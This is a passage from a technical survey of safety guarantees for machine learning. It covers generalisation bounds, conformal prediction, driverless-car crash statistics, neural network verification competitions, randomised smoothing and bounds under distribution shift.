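Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), and reached 70 billion parameters in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). Those results bound how well a model predicts text. Two works from 2026 bound how often a model does its job correctly:

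- Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified models that judge whether another model's output is safe. With about 300,000 examples, the certified error was 17% to 23%, for judges of up to 8 billion parameters. An ordinary form of fine-tuning gave a vacuous bound on the same data because its changes took at least 800,000 bits to describe. The smallest changes took as few as 80 bits.
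- Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certified a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a version with many adjustable parameters, then taught its skills to a version with very few. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

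For an 80-bit change and 300,000 examples, the margin in McAllester's formula is only about 1 percentage point. Most of the certified error therefore comes from mistakes the judges actually make, and a tighter bound would hardly lower it.

None of these results comes close to guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 10,000, and a manufacturer with plenty of labelled data would do better to keep some for testing. If a model got all of 300,000 fresh cases right, the 3/n rule would bound its error rate at one in 100,000. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when labels are scarce. Lamb and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds from as few as 792 examples without setting any aside for testing.

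### A bound from the examples that training needed

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, also use all the data for both training and certification, but they compress the data instead of the model. Their procedure wraps around any training algorithm:

1. Start with an initial model and an empty training set.
2. Among the examples outside the training set, find the one on which the model violates the specification most badly.
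3. Add it to the training set and retrain.
4. Stop when the model satisfies the specification on every example outside the training set.

If the loop stops after using k of N examples, the model has passed on the other N − k without training on them. They are not quite a fresh test set, because the procedure looked at them when it chose what to add. The bound corrects for this. With confidence 1 − α, the failure rate is at most the ε that solves

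(α/N) · Σ [C(m, k) / C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)^−(N − m) = 1, summed over m = k, …, N − 1

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. If the detector needed only 20 of 10,000 encounters, the formula would give a failure rate of at most 0.36% at 95% confidence. That is 12 times the 0.03% from a clean test on 10,000 fresh encounters, but the latter would require another 10,000.

In one experiment, Pick-to-Learn used 2,000 simulated runs of an oscillator to predict the region where it would end up. The bound on the chance of landing outside the region averaged 3.4% at 99% confidence. Conformal prediction, the leading alternative, needed a region more than 10% larger for the same guarantee. Pick-to-Learn can require a lot of computation because it may retrain the model many times, and its bound is poor when the model needs most of its examples.

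### Setting the error rate in advance

In conformal prediction, engineers choose an error rate first, and the method makes the model's answers broad enough to meet it. In split conformal prediction, they keep some cases out of training for calibration. For each of these cases, they compute a score that is high when the model's output fits the true label badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label.

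With 999 calibration cases and a 1% error target, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because 990 is 99% of (999 + 1). For a new image, the system returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The proof ranks the new case's score together with the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 scores are independent draws from one distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The system leaves out the true label only if the new score ranks 991st or higher, which has a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of happening.

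A pedestrian detector run this way sometimes returns both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and the car can slow down when it does. A bad model also meets the target by returning both labels nearly all the time.

The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new images. A particular set of 999 cases may be unrepresentative, so the 990th score guarantees only an error rate below about 1.6% at 95% confidence. Engineers who want a 1% limit at that confidence need the 995th score instead.

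A low average failure rate across images can also hide a high rate in a small group of them. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in 0.56% of Borg and colleagues' test images. If the calibration cases had the same mix, five or six of the 999 would show one, and all of these could be among the nine cases that score above the threshold. The detector could then miss every partly hidden pedestrian and still meet its 1% target. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, which requires at least 99 cases per group at a 1% target, but this protects only groups they have thought of and can recognise in the data.

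Conformal prediction also counts every error as equal. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues removed that restriction in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Their method works for any loss that never increases as the answers become more cautious, such as the share of the pedestrians in an image that the detector misses. Engineers choose the least cautious setting for which

(n/(n + 1)) · (average loss on the calibration cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ r

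Here B is the largest possible loss and r is the target. The expected loss on a new case is then at most r. With 999 calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1, and a 1% target, the calibration losses can total at most 9.

The method needs many calibration cases when harm is rare but severe. If the worst outcome does 100 units of harm, B/(n + 1) is 0.1 with 999 cases, so the method can't certify an expected harm below 0.1 units per encounter, even if the calibration cases contain no harm. It also limits only the average harm, not the harm in the worst cases.

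### What driverless miles show

Kalra and Paddock applied the 3/n rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. They used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

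Crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring a fleet's crash rate takes less driving than measuring its death rate. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared these taxis with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The taxis had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which was 68% lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years.

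If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and 64 crashes are compatible with a range of underlying rates. At the low end of the 95% interval, 64 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. At the high end, 64 or fewer would. For 50 million miles, that gives roughly 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million, far below the human figure. Intervals for the separate cities, calculated the same way, are wider:

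| City | Driverless Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | 95% interval | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 0.4 to 2.5 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 0.4 to 13 | 3.48 |

The IIHS news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 4% above that of human drivers (the study itself has 3%). The comparison is based on two crashes, so it is very weak evidence about whether Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers there.

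The interval from 0.99 to 1.63 accounts only for chance, and the definition of a crash affects the rate more. Waymo has to report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read every incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They were confident about 25 of the 64 crashes they counted and answered "maybe" for the other 39. Without the maybes, Waymo's rate would be 0.5 per million. If they had counted all 372 driverless incidents in their sample, it would be about 7.4, well above the human figure. Including the maybes was cautious, and studies using other methods found similar reductions, but the interval understates the uncertainty in the rate.

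The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study. Human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which implies 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's rate could be as high as 6 per 100 million miles. The evidence on pedestrian crashes is also thin. There was only one, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 3% to 169% of the human rate.

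Waymo publishes its own, more recent figures. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which works out at 3 crashes instead of 58. Injuries to pedestrians occurred in 7 crashes, where the human benchmark predicts about 93. Waymo calculates the benchmark itself, but it publishes the data for others to check. For crashes with any injury it reports a reduction of 82%, close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found with different counting rules. (Part of that reduction comes from empty cars: 31 of the 64 in the IIHS study had nobody inside to be hurt.)

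Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the miles too few. At the human rate in the IIHS study, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. One or none would be decent evidence that Waymo has a lower death rate, but three, the most that is consistent with its serious-crash figure, would not.

Neither data set applies to a new city without further argument. Human crash rates in the table differ by almost a factor of two between cities, partly because reporting rules differ, and none of these cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in Waymo's future locations or for other companies. Most of those companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't compute their crash rates.

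A fleet's software is updated often, and strictly, each release is a new system whose count of clean miles starts at zero. A release that drives 5 million miles without a fatal crash supports an upper limit of 60 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release would have too few on its own. This measures the average safety of the programme well, but the newest release could differ from the average. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. For a new release, Waymo relies on its safety case and pre-deployment tests.

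### Combining miles with prior evidence

Bayesian inference can combine new miles driven with what engineers already know about a car from design reviews, simulations and the record of earlier releases. It ordinarily requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some low value, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020).

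Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the death rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most b, which is higher. After m miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ θe^(−εm) / (θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−bm))

Let b be the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the death rate is at most ε needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is at most b. That is far fewer than the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs 300 million miles, slightly more than their figure.

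So the result depends heavily on θ, and whoever chooses its value has to justify it. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are relevant to choosing θ, but there is no formula for deriving from them a value of 90% rather than 70%.

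A single death reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior can put all of θ on a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. To avoid this, the assessor must also state a smallest believable rate above zero.

Even with prior evidence, testing cannot practically establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years, to become 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁹.

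## Can a trained network be proved correct on every input in a region?

Testing treats a network as a black box, but engineers who have its parameters can also analyse it as a mathematical formula. Neural network verification does this to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. For example, a region might contain every image that differs from a given camera image by at most one grey level in each colour value. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the number of such images has about 72,000 digits, so testing them all is impossible, but a single proof can cover them.

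### The network as a formula

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU network is therefore a set of linear equations plus one condition of the form v = max(0, z) for each ReLU.

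A verification problem consists of a trained network, an input region and an output property. The region is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a pedestrian detector, the property might be that the score for "pedestrian" stays above the score for "no pedestrian". The verifier searches the region for an input that violates the property. Showing that no such input exists proves the property for the whole region. If the verifier does find one, anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it.

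The ReLUs make this search hard. Each is either active (z is positive and passes through) or inactive (the output is 0). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard algorithms solve those quickly. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

### A proof by hand

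Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

We want to prove that y is never negative. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives the bound y ≥ 0 − 1 = −1.

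This bound is true but too weak. To reach −1, the sum would have to be 0 while the difference was 1, and no inputs in the region meet both conditions. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds the two terms separately. In a deep network, the resulting looseness builds up from layer to layer.

A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection. It replaces a ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

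ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z = x₁ − x₂, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The other ReLU needs no relaxation, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this region. So

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

The bound is twice as good, but it still allows negative outputs. To finish the proof, we split the region by the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.
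- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the second ReLU passes its input through, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ ≥ 0.

Verifiers do the same on a large scale. Bound propagation carries limits or lines through the layers. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again only where the bound is still too weak. Bound propagation on its own is sound, meaning that it never accepts a network that violates the property, but it may fail to settle a case. With enough splitting, a verifier for ReLU networks also becomes complete, meaning that it settles every case given enough time.

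### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

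Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad answer on inputs between those tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked the networks with a method that extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. The method starts from values that may break some of the ReLU conditions and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

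Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. They proved on all 42 networks they checked that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, on 41 of 45 networks, which took 110 hours in total. Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. One network was supposed either to continue a weak left turn or to report no conflict when the other aircraft was far above or below. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and the developers planned to retrain it.

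ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well because its networks have only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Engineers can define a region such as "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as limits on those inputs, but nobody can describe "a pedestrian is crossing" as limits on pixel values. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover the networks' advice but don't establish that aircraft following it stay apart.

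### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. They showed that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which names three true-or-false conditions and requires at least one of them to be true. The question is whether any assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to compute a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

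1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result is 1 if at least one condition is true and 0 if none is. If the network adds up the results for n clauses, its output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, and no such verifier exists unless P = NP.

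The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 cases of the ACAS Xu benchmark, with less than two minutes for each case. The benchmark combines the same ten properties with the 45 networks.

### What current verifiers can settle

Those results come from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 cases, each with a network, a region, a property and a time limit. Thirteen tools took part. They earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

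The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 cases (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the year before, against six other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It runs linear bound propagation on a graphics processor and improves the bounds in several ways:

- **Better lines.** From below, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid bound on a ReLU. The tool adjusts these slopes across the whole network to get the best final bound. This is the α in its name.
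- **Use of the splits.** After a split, the bound should use what the split implies, for instance that x₁ ≥ x₂. A box cannot express such a condition, so the tool adds it to the bound with an adjustable weight β.
- **Cutting planes.** The tool also adds linear inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some of the impossible values that the relaxation allows.

Results varied a lot between benchmarks. These are α,β-CROWN's:

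| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photos in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

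Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can change state within the region than on the number of parameters. Some of the VGG-16 cases, for example, allow changes to only a single pixel. The two photo benchmarks leave out images that basic bound propagation can verify, so their results understate what the tools can do on ordinary test images. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign cases, and at least 36 of the 45 properties are false. Most weights in the traffic-sign networks are reduced to +1 or −1.

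A more useful figure for a manufacturer is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. One benchmark tests networks trained to make such proofs easier, using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the unchanged images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0% when every colour value could change by up to 2 of 255 grey levels. For another network, the figures were 85.4% and 60.3%. For changes of up to 8 grey levels, the best certified accuracy was 35.5%, from a network that classified only 57.2% of the unchanged images correctly. Ordinary networks get more than 95% of the unchanged images right, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. At least a third of the images still have no proof of a correct answer, while the braking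 example above allowed one miss in 10,000 encounters.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples in it to expose faulty verifiers. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 wrong answers, and a newcomer called Agate gave 955 because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers and settled 92% of the cases. Its two developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

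These counts may miss some errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In the long run, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A manufacturer could then use a certificate without trusting the verifier that made it.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because verifiers usually treat numbers as exact reals while computers store them with limited precision. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.0001 would allow x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.0001, which gives an output of −0.0001 and so a "counterexample" to the property we just proved. One tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and the competition could count both answers as correct.

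Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is accepted and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised.

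The rule makes the scoring reproducible, but the running program can still differ from the formula. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed and monitored the rounding error, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. A manufacturer could require the property to hold with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

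### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks because it only has to run the network, not analyse its formula. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if the vote is too close.

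Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the next most common one. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Because p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more conservative formula is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

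The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier that changes its answer at a flat boundary. If 99% of the noisy copies lie on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. Moving the image by less than that keeps most of the copies on the same side, so the vote stays the same.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. A photo from the standard ImageNet collection has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values at the usual size. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them is 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003 per value, or about 0.8 of a grey level on the 0–255 scale. The guarantee doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a change of √3 ≈ 1.73.

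p_A isn't known exactly, so it has to be estimated from a sample. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual sample size as 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image. A car whose camera delivers ten images a second would need at least 100,000 runs a second to certify them all. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same answer, the rule for a clean record gives p_A ≥ 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.6. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise.

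Most classifiers do badly on noisy images, so developers either train them on noisy images or first remove the noise with a second network. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, combined a noise remover of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million and trained the classifier on the noise remover's worst mistakes. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They certified only 100 images, so the 95% interval for the 64% result is about 54% to 73%. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images, certified accuracy was 46.6% at a radius of 1.0, compared with 22% for the original 2019 method.

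### Are small pixel changes what matters on a road?

A guarantee against small pixel changes is useful against sensor noise and attackers who alter an image invisibly. Most dangerous failures on a road involve larger changes. Most of the pedestrians that Borg and colleagues' detector missed were partly hidden, and hiding someone's legs behind a parked car changes thousands of pixels completely. A thin haze that brightens every colour value by 10 grey levels moves an ImageNet-sized image by a distance of 15, which is 13 times the radius in the example above.

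A network can also be robust without being correct. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image and in every similar image is robust around that image. A proof for the region around one test image does not apply to the next image from the camera, which needs its own proof.

A region can also include large changes to an image, such as added fog. Suppose engineers describe fog by the formula (1 − t) · x + t · c, where x is the clear image, c is the colour of fog and t is its density. They can place this formula in front of the detector and have the verifier check every t from 0 to 0.3. The combined network has one input instead of 150,528. But the proof only covers fog that follows the formula, and real fog is thicker around distant objects.

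Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition work in a similar way:

- **Camera movement.** The networks recognise indoor objects while the camera shifts or turns slightly. The best tools settled 99 of 100 cases and proved 93 of them. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A car at 70 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in half a microsecond.
- **Slanted handwriting.** A generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that a classifier still reads them correctly. Six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs.
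- **Distance to a vehicle.** One network generates small camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The best tools proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

Researchers can use a generative network to specify changes that nobody can write as a formula. But the network is a learned model, and the proof covers only the images it can produce. Researchers have to test whether these include real images.

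Verification can prove more about controllers, whose inputs are again a few physical quantities. One benchmark tests whether a small drone's controller always brings it back to a stable state from any starting point in a given region. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and disproving 12. In these cases, a second network trained to approximate the physics models the drone's motion, so the proofs depend on that approximation being good enough.

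α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases in which a simplified object detector had to keep finding an object despite small pixel changes in 52 × 52 pixel images. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe specifies rain, snow or a partly hidden pedestrian. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, also identifies large models and real-world validation as persistent gaps.

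So the objection largely holds for a car's camera. Current proofs can completely rule out some bad behaviour in a small controller, but for perception they cover only tiny changes to an image or simplified images. A carmaker could still use a verifier to find errors, since a counterexample is useful even when a full proof isn't feasible.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size because they multiply values that both depend on the input. Straight lines enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The competition's benchmark for image transformers uses networks with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, which classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For changes of one grey level, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases.

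Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but that result is doubtful. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a verifier that accepted every case would also have scored close to 100%.

For language, the competition has a benchmark with two small classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The designers collected many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contains their lists. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases. It proved the classifier correct in 418 and found a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong in the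 other 662.

These proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that supplies its inputs, which could map a new rewording to a point outside the box. Counterexamples are also harder to interpret than they are for images, because the point may not correspond to any sentence. Randomised smoothing scales to larger models, but its usual form adds noise to numbers, and the words in a sentence can't naturally be changed by small amounts as pixel brightness can.

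## What remains of a guarantee when the data change?

A detector might miss 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If 1% of the test encounters are at night, its miss rate in the test is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%. If 20% of the encounters in use are at night, the miss rate is 1.08%, about seven times as high, although the model hasn't changed. A bound computed from the test would still hold for the test's mix of day and night, but it could be false on the road, however many encounters the testers used.

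Here the engineers can at least do the calculation, because the test included some night driving. It is much harder to guarantee anything about conditions the test left out.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Suppose engineers have labelled images from the day and unlabelled images from the night, and the night images show dim upright shapes unlike anything seen by day. These shapes could all be pedestrians or all be posts. The training data are identical in both cases, even if the engineers collect more labelled day images or unlabelled night images, so any training method produces the same detector in both. Each answer it gives for a night image is wrong in exactly one of the two cases. Its night error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

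In each world, a single fixed rule gives the right answer by day and at night, and only the mix of inputs changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is a comparatively mild kind of change, but the example shows that assuming it isn't enough for a guarantee. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a stronger result. Successful learning still isn't guaranteed if we add to covariate shift only one of two further assumptions, that the old and new inputs are similarly distributed or that some available classifier does well on both.

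A detector that may abstain escapes the argument. If it gives no answer for the dim shapes, it makes no errors in either world.

### Assuming that the shift is small

The standard bound for a changed distribution comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of classifier h on the source data, where engineers trained it, and ε_T(h) its error rate on the target data, where people use it. Then

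ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ

D measures how far the inputs have shifted. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen type, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of h\*, the classifier for which that sum is smallest.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on the target.
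2. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on the source plus D.
3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

If the source error is 0.15%, D is 3% and λ is 0.5%, the target error is at most their sum, 3.65%. In the two-worlds example, some pairs of classifiers agree on every day image and disagree on every night image, so D is 100%. The bound still holds, but it allows any target error.

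Engineers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but the margin for sampling error depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 999 inputs, the VC dimension is 1,000. With a million unlabelled images from each distribution and 95% confidence, the margin is 68 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 7.5 billion images. λ generally cannot be estimated without target labels, which nobody has, as Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. He also tightened the bound by showing that a different training objective removes the source error term. If the best classifier errs on 5% of inputs from each distribution, λ is 10%, and the bound falls from 15% plus the shift term to 10% plus the shift term.

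Distributionally robust optimisation avoids λ by choosing a set of distributions in advance and bounding the error on the worst of them. Engineers can also train a model to minimise this worst-case error, which gives the method its name. In a simple version, the set contains every distribution in which no situation is more than Λ times as common as in the test. Errors are then at most Λ times as common too. If night driving rises from 1% to 20%, Λ must be 20, which limits the miss rate to 20 × 0.149% = 2.98%, compared with the true 1.08%. This worst case is the conditional value at risk for the worst 5% of encounters. The set excludes any distribution that includes situations with zero probability under the test distribution, since 20 times zero is zero.

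Another version allows new images, but limits how far they are from the old ones. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that images have to move to turn one into the other, using the cheapest way of matching them. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the standard bound for it:

expected loss after the shift ≤ expected loss before + ρ · L

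Here ρ is the largest Wasserstein distance allowed, and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance.

The thin haze from the last section moved an ImageNet-sized image by a distance of 15. If a fifth of the images become hazy, ρ must be about 3. To keep the increase in expected loss below 1 percentage point, L must then be at most 0.0033, which means the loss can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least about 300. An all-black image and an all-white one are only 388 apart, so hardly any useful detector could meet this condition. L also depends on the right answer, which can change abruptly as a pedestrian comes into view. Gokavarapu and colleagues compute L from the network alone, but their proof overlooks such changes. The bound is more promising for a controller with a few physical inputs and a loss that changes smoothly.

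### Correcting for a known shift

If engineers know how much more or less common each input is in use than in the test, they can correct the measured error rate. Let w(x) be the probability of input x in use divided by its probability in the test. Weighting each test result by w(x) gives an estimate of the error rate in use, as in Dietterich's simulated runway tests. In the day-and-night example, a night encounter gets a weight of 20 and a day encounter gets 0.81.

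Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, applied the same idea to conformal prediction. The ordinary method gives every calibration case the same influence on the threshold. The weighted method gives case i the share

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

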